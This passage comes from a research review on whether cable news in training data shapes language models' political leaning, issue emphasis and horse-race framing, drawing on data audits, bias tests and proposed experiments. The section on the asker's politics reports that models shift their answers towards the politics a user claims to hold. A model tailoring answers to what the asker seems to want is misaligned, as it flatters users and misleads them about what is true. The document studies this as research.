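In the sixth study, Waight and colleagues looked for the same pattern elsewhere. They selected 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, so that the country's own media would probably supply much of the text about its politics in that language. They asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions in English and in the national language, using about 134 prompts per country. GPT-4o or Claude Opus judged which answer was more favourable to the country. The researchers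 compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, an annual ranking by Reporters Without Borders.

The less free a country's press, the more favourable the answers about its government tended to be in its own language, compared with English. The pattern did not appear when the researchers used the same languages to ask about the United States and China, so these languages don't produce more favourable answers about every government. Comparing with Spanish or Chinese instead of English gave similar results, except for Claude Sonnet with Chinese. But countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, so a correlation across 37 countries can't rule out every other explanation.

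In countries with the freest press, answers in the national language were about as favourable as those in English, or less so. The paper links this to research suggesting that competition between media outlets can create demand for negative news. American cable channels compete with each other and spend much of their airtime attacking politicians, so their transcripts might make a model more negative about both parties without making it favour either.

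The models in these studies are now old, but Waight and colleagues repeated the second, fourth and sixth studies with the latest models available when the paper came out in 2026, and found the same patterns. They report these newer results on a companion website. The third study, in which they changed the training data, remains the strongest evidence about cause and effect.

### Text that comes last and alone

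In all three training experiments, the model met the news after it had finished its original pretraining. The researchers also gave it the chosen news without a counterweight of other text. In ordinary pretraining, cable transcripts would be scattered among trillions of other tokens. At each step, the training software adjusts the model using a batch of text, and the adjustment is roughly a weighted average:

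adjustment = (1 − w) × adjustment from other text + w × adjustment from cable text

Here, w is the share of the batch that comes from cable, so it would be 1 in an experiment that uses only cable text. If a corpus of 6 trillion tokens contained one full copy of the cable archive, w would be about 0.0004. A batch of 4 million tokens would then contain about 1,600 tokens of cable news, or eight minutes of talk. The rest of the batch might include newspaper articles, speeches and blog posts about the same politicians, which could shift the model in the opposite direction. The experiments included little or no text that could do this.

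The order of training also matters, because later training can overwrite what a model learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that this forgetting may have strengthened their result, because they trained their model on the state's articles last. They cite an experiment by Leybzon and Kervadec (2024), which found that models tend to memorize phrases at higher rates when the phrases appear later in training. That experiment tested recitation of text, and the effect of order on political opinions could be larger or smaller.

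Experimental settings can increase the effect further. Feng and colleagues allowed up to 20 passes through each corpus. Waight and colleagues kept the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the model, constant throughout, whereas developers usually lower it towards the end of ordinary pretraining.

A model's existing knowledge probably matters too. Llama 2 had been trained on so little Chinese that there may have been almost no earlier text to dilute the effect of a few thousand articles. Any large English model has already been trained on an enormous amount of text about Donald Trump, so a few thousand more segments may change the model little. The small shifts that Feng and colleagues usually found in English models fit this explanation, although they used different models and a different test.

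However, the full cable archive contains about 2.5 billion tokens, more than 700 times as many as the 6,400 scripted examples. A large amount of text spread thinly through training might have a greater effect than a small amount at the end, but none of these experiments compared the two.

A researcher could test whether it matters when a model is trained on cable transcripts by giving the same set to three copies of a small open model. The first copy would get the transcripts scattered through its pretraining, the second in a midtraining stage like that of *Olmo 3*, and the third on their own at the end of training. The midtraining copy matters because developers choose the text for that stage carefully and use it late in training. If a quality filter favoured transcripts, cable could have more influence at that stage than its share of the whole corpus suggests.

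Until someone runs that comparison, continued pretraining is most useful for ruling out effects of cable transcripts. If further training on a large set of transcripts alone did not change a model's answers, the same text would be unlikely to have much effect when mixed into a full pretraining corpus. If the answers did change, that would show only that an effect is possible.

### From one state to three rival channels

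Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence models most when it produces a large amount of text, phrases its main ideas consistently, and uses a language that is scarce in training data and mostly confined to one country. In a smaller study of vaccination schedules, they found signs that public health authorities can influence models too, so the mechanism isn't limited to authoritarian governments. American cable news, however, is a poor match for the conditions they describe.

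| | Chinese state media | American cable news |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 3.28% to 23.98% of Chinese documents that name leaders or institutions | Perhaps 0.5% of political text, if a corpus has one full copy |
| Phrasing | Officials set phrases that many newspapers repeat | Presenters mostly speak freely, and rival channels choose different words |
| Direction | Consistently favourable to the government | Different on each channel, and changing over time |
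| Language | Chinese, with much less text in most American companies' training data | English, which cable shares with its critics |

The two figures for the amount of text aren't strictly comparable, because one counts documents that share passages with state media and the other estimates a share of tokens, but the gap is probably real. Censorship also removes some of the text that would contradict Chinese state media. Criticism of Fox News isn't censored on the English web, and much of it quotes Fox at length, so the training data includes the channel's words together with arguments against them.

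The effect of disagreement between channels is harder to assess, because none of the three training experiments deliberately gave a model opposing sources. Feng and colleagues used left-leaning and right-leaning corpora separately, and the scripted Chinese articles all supported the same government. If a model trained on both Fox and MSNBC, their effects might cancel out and leave its answers unchanged, or it might learn both styles and use whichever fits the prompt.

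The Chinese results give some support to the second possibility. The scripted articles had the strongest effect in their own language and a weaker effect in languages that share few tokens with it, so their effect depended partly on cues in the prompt. In English, a presenter's name or the format of a panel discussion could act as a similar cue.

A good experiment on cable news would use the comparison sets from the study of Llama. Researchers would train five versions of a current model: one on Fox transcripts, one on MSNBC transcripts, one on an equal mixture of both, one on broadcast news transcripts about the same subjects in the same weeks, and one on random English web text. Comparing the cable versions with the broadcast version would separate the effect of cable's slant from the effects of subject matter and spoken language. The mixed version would show whether the two channels' slants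 cancel out, if researchers tested it with both plain questions and prompts that resemble cable television.

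## Political leaning: training data compared with model answers

On most tests from 2026, chatbots lean left on American politics. The usual exception is xAI's Grok, which some tests place near the centre or to the right of it. The tests measure finished products, so their scores reflect the combined effects of the training corpus, post-training and the test itself. Cable news may have contributed to these scores, but a score alone can't show how much.

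### Results from 2026

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models 1,540 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and compared their answers with those of Americans who lean Democratic or Republican. OpinionQA, a 2023 test described in Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models*, made a similar comparison. Depending on the model, Törnberg and Schimmel found that the answers were closer to the Democrats' on 57% to 63% of all the questions, and on 75% to 82% of the 293 questions that divided the parties most.

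Models also mostly lean left in tests without multiple-choice answers. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) scored which arguments eight models mentioned, put first and developed at greatest length. All eight scored as economically left-wing and socially libertarian, though some only slightly. Grok 4 opened 52% of its answers with an economically left-wing argument, and GPT-4o opened 61% that way. *PoliticsBench* (2026) had eight models role-play political scenarios and scored them from −100 (conservative) to 100 (liberal). Seven averaged between 19 and 39, while Grok averaged −8, which was not significantly different from zero.

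How far left a model seems depends on whom researchers compare it with. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, asked 43 models to vote on bills in Congress, decide Supreme Court cases and answer a national voter survey. On the main dimension that separates the parties in Congress, the models spread across nearly the whole gap between Democrats and Republicans. Compared with voters, every model fell on the Democratic side, and the most liberal were further left than the average strong Democrat.

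Strong liberal and conservative positions can also cancel out in an average. Mistral Large gave liberal answers on health care, immigration and abortion but a strongly conservative one on policing. Across all models and issues, about half of the positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's and about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's.

### The asker's politics

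Törnberg and Schimmel then repeated the 500 most partisan questions with one added sentence, in which the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican or a progressive Democrat.

| Stated identity of the asker | Questions on which models were closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| None | 70% to 77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85% to 93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14% to 43% |

Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that the models adapt their answers to whoever seems to be asking, and that the standard test already implies an asker who wants a Democratic answer. Asked which answer the asker wanted, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time even when the asker stated no identity. In a separate check, 94% of the models' descriptions of the likely asker mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic.

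The models may also have treated "as a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer conservatively, and a model's stated expectations are weak evidence of how it reached an answer. But one sentence reversed the result for all six models, which seriously undermines the view that a leaning score measures a fixed trait.

Models' tendency to adapt their answers to the asker seems to come mainly from post-training. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) tested whether hints in a prompt, such as a suggested answer, changed models' answers. Four of five base models changed their answers only 0.2% to 4% as often as the assistants made from them. The part of a leaning score that comes from adapting to the asker is therefore weak evidence of slant in the pretraining text.

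Refusals complicate the score further. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), GPT refused to take a position on abortion in 7% of cases, while the other five assistants refused in 76% to 100%. A score that ignores refusals would leave out most of those five assistants' responses on abortion.

### The case against questionnaires

Many early studies used the political compass test, the 62-statement questionnaire that Feng and colleagues gave to their partisan models. Paul Röttger and colleagues challenged this practice in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024). According to *Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025), Röttger's team showed that changing the instruction before a statement significantly alters a model's answers and its place on the compass.

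Faulborn and colleagues add that the test has little documentation and includes irrelevant statements, such as one about astrology. Törnberg and Schimmel counted 36 statements where agreeing counts as right-wing and 20 where it counts as left-wing. A model that tends to agree with everything would score to the right, so this imbalance can't explain why models score to the left.

To make the measurement more reliable, Faulborn and colleagues put each statement to the models in 30 ways. They used the original wording, a paraphrase and a politically reversed version, each with ten different instructions. For each side, they subtracted the share of answers that disagreed with its statements from the share that agreed, then combined the two results:

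leaning = (net agreement with the right − net agreement with the left) / 2

The result runs from −1 (left) to 1 (right). A model that agrees with every statement or answers at random scores zero. The assistants still leaned left, but the political compass exaggerated the lean of some models, including GPT-3.5.

Questionnaires may also poorly predict how a model judges an actual proposal. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire, and all scored to the left of the average member of parliament. Barmettler then asked leading models to vote on 48 real referendums, using summaries from the government's information booklets. On these votes, most of the eight models in the main comparison agreed most with centre and centre-right parties. Compared with the questionnaire, agreement with the Social Democrats fell by 37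 percentage points, while agreement with the centre-right FDP fell by 6.

Part of that fall came from replacing four possible answers with yes or no, and part came from caution about change. Grok voted yes on only three of the 48 proposals and opposed progressive and conservative ones at similar rates. If a model opposes change in general, its vote against a left-wing proposal is not evidence of a right-wing slant.

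### Writing tasks, paired prompts and user ratings

Röttger and colleagues later built IssueBench (2025), which uses millions of realistic requests for help writing about political issues. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) applied a similar method to the 2026 Swedish election. It reports that in the American version, every model's text was closer to the Democratic Party's positions than to the Republican Party's. In Sweden, Grok's text was equally close to the Social Democrats and the right-wing Moderates. GPT usually wrote balanced text, while Grok and DeepSeek more often wrote text that only supported a position.

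Wording affects a model's answers even when the requests are realistic. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) found that prompts built from templates tended to produce more polarized answers than prompts written by a language model. Answers also varied by subject, with Grok 4.3 leaning towards urgent action on climate change but staying close to neutral on immigration.

OpenAI says in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) that ChatGPT should not be biased in any direction. To test for bias, it asks ChatGPT about 100 topics in five ways each, with wording that ranges from liberal to conservative, according to *OpenAI is trying to clamp down on ‘bias’ in ChatGPT*. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reports that GPT-5 showed 30% less bias than earlier models.

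Anthropic tests models for political even-handedness with pairs of requests from opposite sides. In an example from eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias*, the model has to argue in one answer that the Affordable Care Act strengthens health care and in another that the law weakens it. A grader checks whether the two answers are equally detailed and engaged. *Anthropic details how it measures Claude’s wokeness* reports that in November 2025, two Claude models scored 94% and 95% for even-handedness, GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%.

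Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check on 250 prompts with GPT-5 as the grader. The two graders differed most over Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes gave credit for a polite, neutral reply that didn't do the task.

Paired requests help reveal unequal treatment, but a model that had learned the styles of both Fox and MSNBC might score well by writing two equally forceful essays.

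Researchers can also ask users whether they see a political slant in models' answers. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes work by Andrew Hall and two coauthors in which users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. A small change to the prompt made many models' answers more neutral and more trusted. These ratings reflect users' perceptions, and users may judge balance by the channels they watch.

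### Left and right documents in training data

Tanise Ceron and colleagues compared models' answers with their training data in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, posted in September 2025 and since revised. They chose Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, whose training data don't overlap. They drew a uniform random sample of up to 500,000 documents from each dataset, excluding code, mathematics and non-English text. They processed the smallest dataset in full.

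Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, labelled each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. If one model labelled a document neutral and the other labelled it left- or right-leaning, the document kept the left or right label. If one labelled it left-leaning and the other right-leaning, it kept Gemma's label.

| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
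| Dolma 3 | Pretraining, Olmo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Midtraining, Olmo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining, Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining, Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Dolci Instruct SFT | Example answers, Olmo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Dolci Instruct DPO | Preferences, Olmo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset. The post-training data contain less political text than the pretraining data, but that text is more one-sided.

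Some of the classifier's labeling errors raise the ratio and others lower it. On 2,923 American news articles rated by human annotators, the classifier found only 59% of the left-leaning articles but 75% of the right-leaning ones. Of the labels it assigned, 83% of the left labels and 80% of the right labels were correct. If the error rates were the same in Dolma 3, the true ratio would be about 2.3 instead of 1.77.

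False alarms are harder to correct for. The classifier labelled 14% of the neutral news articles left or right. The false-alarm rate on ordinary web pages must be lower, since the classifier gave only 6% of Dolma 3's documents a political label. Even a 2% rate would account for about a third of those labels. Ceron and colleagues also checked the classifier on 145 documents from training data, where it did better, but none of those documents were neutral, so this check couldn't measure false alarms.

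The classifier's instructions may add to the problem. They list "death tax" as a right-leaning term and "estate tax" as a left-leaning one, although "estate tax" is the tax's legal name and often appears in neutral writing.

Ceron and colleagues also checked the web addresses of documents in three of the datasets. In Dolma 3, 1.09% of documents came from left-leaning news outlets and 0.20% from right-leaning ones. This check doesn't rely on the classifier's ratio, but its list of outlets is uneven, with 74 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning. On average, each left-leaning outlet on the list contributed only about 1.5 times as many documents as each right-leaning one.

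This approach has two drawbacks for studying cable news. The paper doesn't report each outlet separately, although its method of matching web addresses could identify cnn.com. The ratios also count documents rather than words, so an hour-long transcript counts the same as a short blog post, even though it contributes far more tokens in pretraining.

### What a correlation of 0.88 means

Ceron and colleagues measured the models' political leanings with 239 statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries. One statement is that childcare should be free for at least three days a week, and agreement with it counts as support for a larger welfare state. The researchers used six versions of each statement, including a negation and a reversal, and combined each version with 12 instructions. They sampled 30 answers to each combination, or 2,160 per statement.

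They sorted the statements into eight policy issues and calculated a model's stance on each:

stance = Σ (direction × answer) / number of statements

The answer runs from −1 (disagree) to 1 (agree). The direction is 1 if agreeing means supporting the policy and −1 if agreeing means opposing it. A model that always supports a policy has a stance of 1, and one that alternates between supporting and opposing it has a stance near 0.

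GPT-5.4 mini classified training documents as supporting or opposing each policy. A dataset's stance on a policy is the number of supporting documents minus the number of opposing ones, divided by their sum. In RefinedWeb, 839 documents supported more environmental protection and 217 opposed it, which gives a stance of 0.59.

The researchers then correlated each model's eight stances with those of its training data. The average correlation across seven comparisons was 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation between Pythia and the Pile was the lowest, at 0.66, and was not statistically significant because Pythia gave so many invalid answers. Five of the seven comparisons involve versions of Olmo 3, so they are not independent tests.

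The correlation sounds stronger than it is, because a shared left lean is enough to produce a high correlation. Four of the eight policies are left-wing, such as a larger welfare state, and four are right-wing, such as stricter limits on immigration. A dataset and a model that both lean left will tend to have positive stances on the first four and negative stances on the others.

The paper's document counts allow a test of this with a hypothetical model that takes the left-wing side equally strongly on all eight issues. Its answers would not reflect which issues are most one-sided in the data, yet their correlation with RefinedWeb would be 0.91, slightly higher than the 0.88 for Falcon 2, which was trained on RefinedWeb. The paper's result is therefore good evidence that data and models lean the same way, but weak evidence that models learn their position on each issue from the balance of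 documents about it.

The method also can't identify where a stance came from. The pretraining datasets are so alike that their stances correlate at 0.96 on average. RefinedWeb and Dolma 3 correlate at 0.956, so Falcon's stances must also correlate with Dolma 3's at about 0.70 or more, even though Dolma 3 wasn't in Falcon's training data. Because the method can't distinguish between whole corpora, it can't isolate the influence of CNN or Fox within one.

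Ceron and colleagues state that their correlations don't establish cause. The statements are also European, which limits what they can show about the influence of American television. They can show whether a model's answers favour welfare spending, but probably not whether they are hostile towards Donald Trump or Joe Biden.

### How much of the lean comes from post-training

A rival explanation for left-leaning answers is that post-training creates most of the lean. Aldahoul and colleagues tested this by giving the voter survey to three base models and to the assistants made from them. On their scale, zero was near the political centre, and the average strong Democrat scored −3.06 in the 2022 survey. The base versions of Falcon 3 and Qwen 2.5 scored close to the centre, while the base version of Llama 3.1 70B already scored −1.73. After post-training, all three scored around −2.75, which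 meant Falcon had moved left by 2.9 points, Qwen by 3.4 and Llama by 1.0.

Faulborn and colleagues also found that post-trained models lean further left than base models. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) tested seven pairs of base models and assistants for national bias by describing conflicts between two countries and asking which country had acted more justifiably. In six of the seven pairs, post-training moved answers towards the side associated with the developer's country or region. For example, the base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral on China, but the assistant strongly favoured China.

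These comparisons are difficult because base models continue text instead of following instructions. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) points out that incoherent answers could make a real lean look smaller. If a base model answered a share q of the questions at random, its expected score would be:

measured score = (1 − q) × true score

Random answers alone probably don't explain what Aldahoul and colleagues found. When they reversed the order of "support" and "oppose", their base models gave the same answer more than 85% of the time. The models could therefore have answered at most about 30% of the questions at random, which would shrink a true score of −2.75 only to about −1.9.

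The reversal would not remove a habit of choosing the word "support", though, and that habit could produce a similar mix of liberal and conservative answers. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that their base models may also have leanings that multiple-choice questions don't reveal.

The results for Olmo 3 suggest that pretraining contributes at least some of the direction of the model's political leaning. The base model's stances point the same way as those of its later versions and correlate with the pretraining data at about 0.92. After the model was trained on example answers, its stances correlated with those answers at 0.96. Post-training could still have had a large effect despite the small difference between these figures, because correlation ignores how strong the stances are. If post-training tripled every stance, the correlation would stay the same.

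Other experiments show how quickly post-training can change a model's views. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked models' answers about subjects such as immigration during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. Training a small Llama model on answers from WildChat raised its average probability of giving a neutral reply on immigration by 0.38, mostly within the first 9% of training. Training the same model on a different dataset, Alpaca, made it more supportive of immigration. Later training on standard preference data changed its views much less.

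In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained base models on answers to 200 survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans disagree. They varied the share of answers that matched the Democratic majority from 0% to 100%. The models' answers were more one-sided than the ones they were trained on. On questions outside the training data, their answers shifted in the same direction, but less.

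A further round of fine-tuning on balanced answers brought even extreme models back to the middle. This suggests that developers could override a lean a model picked up from cable transcripts, at least on the questions they cover. Real post-training data contain few direct answers to survey questions, so the effect is probably weaker in practice.

However, slant from post-training can partly originate in pretraining. Developers often use a reward model, which scores answers during training and usually starts out as a pretrained language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) trained reward models from different base models on identical data and found that differences in their values persisted. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) found that reward models trained to prefer true statements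 tended to lean left.

Slant can also pass from one model to another. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the neutral tone of models trained on WildChat to GPT-3.5, which wrote many of the answers in that dataset. Liu and colleagues found that student models picked up a teacher model's political preferences even from training text with no explicit opinion questions. If cable transcripts had influenced an older model, a newer model trained on its output could inherit some of that influence, even if its own training data contained no transcripts.

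On current evidence, post-training accounts for a large part of the left lean that tests find in assistants. The share that comes from pretraining is uncertain, mainly because nobody has a fully convincing way to measure a base model's politics.

### Reading a leaning score for signs of cable news

Different causes can produce the same leaning score. The table shows four hypothetical models that all score −20 on a scale where negative numbers mean left. The table adds the effects together, but real effects may not combine that way.

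| Model | Other pretraining text | Fox transcripts | CNN and MSNBC transcripts | Post-training and test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −5 | 0 | 0 | −15 | −20 |
| B | −5 | +8 | −8 | −15 | −20 |
| C | −10 | +8 | −3 | −15 | −20 |
| D | −5 | +1 | −6 | −10 | −20 |

A model's political score, whether left-leaning or zero, neither confirms nor refutes an influence from cable news. Cable news could have no effect on one model, have two strong effects that cancel out in another, and move others to the right or left.

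Data audits have the same problem on a larger scale. If Dolma 3 contained one full copy of the cable archive, and slanted text made up the same share of tokens as of documents, removing Fox's transcripts would raise the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning text by about 0.01, and removing CNN's and MSNBC's would lower it by about 0.01. Both changes are smaller than the sampling error, which puts the ratio anywhere from 1.73 to 1.82. Left-leaning news outlets supply about 1% of Dolma 3's documents, while the cable archive would supply about 0.04% of its tokens, so newspapers and news sites are a much more likely source of any lean that comes from journalism.

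Scores for each issue are more informative than an average, but they can also be explained in several ways. Aldahoul and colleagues found that most models were to the left of strong Democrats on health care, government spending, climate and welfare. On gun control, immigration and taxes, most fell between strong Democrats and strong Republicans. Fox gives more time to immigration and taxes than the broadcast networks do, so its transcripts might have pulled models to the right on those two issues. But conservative newspapers, blogs and speeches discuss them too. Strong Democrats may also hold more left-wing views on these issues than on others, which would make the same model look more moderate.

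## Agenda and horse-race framing in what models write

Researchers have to ask a model open questions and code its answers to find out which issues it raises unprompted and how it frames them. Several teams have done this for issue choice and for framing in general, but nobody appears to have published a count of how often language models present politics as a horse race.

### Which issues chatbots raise

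Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, asked ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot neutral questions in the week before the 2024 US presidential election. One was "What issues should I care the most about during american elections?" GPT-4o then checked each answer for 15 issues, such as abortion, immigration and Social Security. The researchers used two pre-election surveys to work out which party's voters cared more about each issue:

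issue leaning = share of Republican voters who chose it − share of Democratic voters who chose it

ChatGPT mentioned issues roughly in proportion to their importance to the public as a whole. It also seems to have mentioned issues that matter mainly to Republicans almost twice as often as those that matter mainly to Democrats, although its opinions lean left on most tests. The issues a model emphasizes can evidently differ from what its political leaning would suggest.

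The researchers also compared the answers with 18,368 election stories from 20 leading US newspapers. ChatGPT gave more attention than the newspapers to issues that both parties' voters care about. But the researchers coded only the headlines and web addresses of the newspaper stories, while they coded ChatGPT's answers in full. A headline usually has room for one issue, while an answer may list eight, so ChatGPT would look more balanced even if its priorities came from the newspapers. The US results also come from only 77 answers, and a question that asks for issues can't show whether a model would otherwise focus on polls.

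In a parallel study of the 2024 European Parliament election, ChatGPT mentioned radical-right parties more than polls or past results justified, but no more than news outlets did. A model that had learned from the news which parties are prominent would behave this way.

Stefan Geiß likewise found that during Norway's 2025 election campaign, chatbots asked conventional questions emphasized nearly the same issues and candidates as search engines and news sites. The main difference was that the chatbots gave all the major parties similar attention, while the news concentrated on the largest. When a question mentioned the user's occupation or ideology, the chatbots switched to issues and parties that matched it.

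The resemblance to news extends to foreign affairs. *“The architect of the invasion” vs. “a symbol of resilience”* (2026) examined how four chatbots described the war in Ukraine in November 2024. The chatbots' emphasis, tone and moral judgements were mostly similar to those of US and European news organizations.

None of these studies compares models with cable news. A researcher could make the comparison using the distance formula that Hosseinmardi and colleagues used for television stations, substituting a model for one station. If the model's topics were closer to Fox's than to those of ABC or the *New York Times*, cable would be a possible source.

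### How often models add a frame

*Measuring Political Bias in Large Language Models* (Bang et al., 2024) separates what a model says about a political issue from how it says it. Summaries are good for studying this because the source article supplies the facts and the model chooses only what to stress.

Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, examined 15,499 summaries of BBC articles by 27 models. In one example, a human summary reported that shops in South Africa had sold donkey, buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages, while a model's summary described a "growing scandal". Three OpenAI models voted on whether each summary was framed. Experts labelled 320 of the summaries as a check. They agreed that 77.8% of the summaries the models had called framed were framed, but they also found framing in 16.3% of the others. The researchers used these figures to correct the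 totals:

framing rate = 0.778 × share labelled framed + 0.163 × share labelled not framed

Human summaries of political news had a framing rate of about 53%, and nearly all the larger models exceeded it. In health and science, the human rate was 31%, and many larger models exceeded that too. Models with extra training on BBC articles and their human summaries framed less often than the same kinds of models without it, probably by 8 to 19 percentage points. A modest amount of training text can therefore change how often a model frames the news.

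The models are mostly old, from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and early versions of Claude. A yes-or-no label also can't distinguish a horse-race frame from a moral or economic one, so a high rate of framing in political news doesn't show whether the models focus on polls or tactics.

Models slant whole articles too. Yoo and Shin, in *Fair or Framed?*, analyzed 10,850 news articles that seven models wrote from sets of opinions on 31 topics. Neutral articles were rare even when the opinions were evenly balanced. When the side a model favored was in the minority, its articles amplified that side; otherwise they followed the majority.

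### The missing count of horse-race answers

*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) provides the best existing material for such a count. The researchers put 573 questions, each in 22 versions, to 12 models almost every day from July to November 2024, and published the answers. Some of the questions suit a study of framing well. One, repeated for 17 issues, asks about the importance of the issue and the debate around it.

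Many of the other questions would be useless for counting horse-race answers, because 274 of the 573 ask the model to forecast votes or exit polls, and any answer to those has to discuss the contest. The count needs questions that can be answered without discussing it.

Refusals also complicate a count of frames. Many of the models declined to predict the winner, presumably because their developers had trained them not to. A rule against forecasts would lower a model's horse-race share without removing anything it had learned in pretraining. Cen and colleagues got around the refusals by asking how different groups would answer exit-poll questions. Suppose a model's answers imply that 60% of Harris voters, 20% of Trump voters and 38% of all voters would choose a certain answer. If only those two groups vote, Harris's implied share *h* must satisfy 60*h* + 20(1 − *h*) = 38, which gives 45%.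 The models' answers were inconsistent, implying a Harris win on some questions and a Trump win on others.

Newer audits measure qualities other than agenda and horse-race framing. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a test by Forum AI in which 90% of four chatbots' election answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. An answer that discussed only polling could still pass on all three.

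### How people and models code frames

*Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025) calls frames that are not tied to one issue, such as the horse race, "issue-generic". One coding rule can therefore cover taxes, abortion and elections. That rule could start from *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), which defines horse-race bias as exaggerated portrayal of events as "personal wins or losses of an individual or a group" and gives the headline "Taylor Swift Scores Win Over Donald Trump" as an example. For counting, the definition would work better without "exaggerated", because two coders can agree that a sentence is about winning and still disagree about whether it exaggerates.

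Language models can apply rules for identifying frames to thousands of texts, but early results were poor. In *Human Interest or Conflict?*, Alonso del Barrio, Tiel and Gatica-Perez (2024) tested GPT-3.5 on 2,000 items from two Dutch television news programmes, *EenVandaag* and *Nieuwsuur*. They transcribed the speech automatically and translated it into English. One trained annotator and GPT-3.5 each chose the main frame of every item from five options: conflict, human interest, economic, morality and attribution of responsibility. The annotator and the model agreed on 48.3% of items from *EenVandaag* and 38.7% from *Nieuwsuur*.

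Some of that agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The counts in the paper imply a kappa of about 0.27 for *EenVandaag* and 0.15 for *Nieuwsuur*. The jury of models in *Frame In, Frame Out* reached 0.62 agreement with experts, on an easier yes-or-no task.

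GPT-3.5 also overused the conflict label. It applied the label to 1,003 items (50%), while the annotator applied it to 467 (23%). It labelled two thirds of the responsibility items as conflict. The annotator explained that she chose responsibility when one party accused another of causing a problem, but GPT-3.5 almost never made that distinction. A coder with the same habit would label policy disputes as horse-race coverage.

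The human labels also have weaknesses. The only annotator found the automatic transcripts hard to read and said she drifted towards the labels she used most. In the team's earlier study of headlines, GPT-3.5 and the annotators agreed 49% of the time, but the annotators accepted GPT-3.5's label 75% of the time when they saw it without knowing its source. Human checks are therefore stricter when people choose their own label first.

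Some measures of agreement make a model look better at coding frames than it is. In *Beyond the Battlefield* (2025), a small Mistral model listed all the frames it found in 32,000 articles that people had already coded. The two lists shared at least one frame in 95.7% of the articles. But averaged across frames, only 39% of the model's labels were correct, and it found 58% of the frames people had marked. Current models would probably do better than the older ones described here, but a researcher would have to measure by how much.

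### A test for contest framing

A researcher could test for this framing by asking a model several hundred open questions, half about elections and half about policy. A model could answer "What should I know about the Senate race in Ohio?" with polls, the candidates' positions, or both. It could answer "What was the estate tax bill about?" by describing the tax, the Speaker's political troubles, or both. The policy questions could draw on *IssueBench*, which has neutral versions of 212 issues taken from real users' chats. The questions should not mention the user's job or politics, since these change the answers.

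Web search should be off in tests of how training on cable news transcripts affects a model's framing. With search on, a model could repeat a recent panel discussion without having trained on a transcript. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports a study in which chatbots frequently cited YouTube clips of interviews and news coverage.

Coders would then sort each answer by its main emphasis:

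| Code | Rule | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Contest | Mostly about who is ahead, tactics, or who gains or loses politically | "The defeat leaves the Speaker weaker before the midterms." |
| Substance | Mostly about problems, policies and their effects | "The bill would have ended the federal tax on inheritances." |
| Neither | A refusal, or only dates and procedures | "The House votes again in March." |

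For comparison, the same coders would sort passages of similar length about the same events from cable transcripts, newspapers and reference works. They should not know each text's source. Haider and colleagues take a similar precaution with news articles. GPT-4o labels each article without being given the publisher, and trained annotators check a random sample every day.

The number of answers depends on how small a difference the test has to detect. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing two true shares, *p*₁ and *p*₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each model must give about this many answers:

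n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For shares of 30% and 40%, the bracket is 0.21 + 0.24 = 0.45 and the squared difference is 0.01. The first term is about 7.85, so *n* is about 353, and detecting a smaller difference takes far more answers.

| Contest share of the two models | Answers needed from each |
|---|---|
| 30% and 40% | 353 |
| 30% and 35% | 1,374 |
| 30% and 32% | 8,390 |
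| 30% and 30.1% | 3.3 million |

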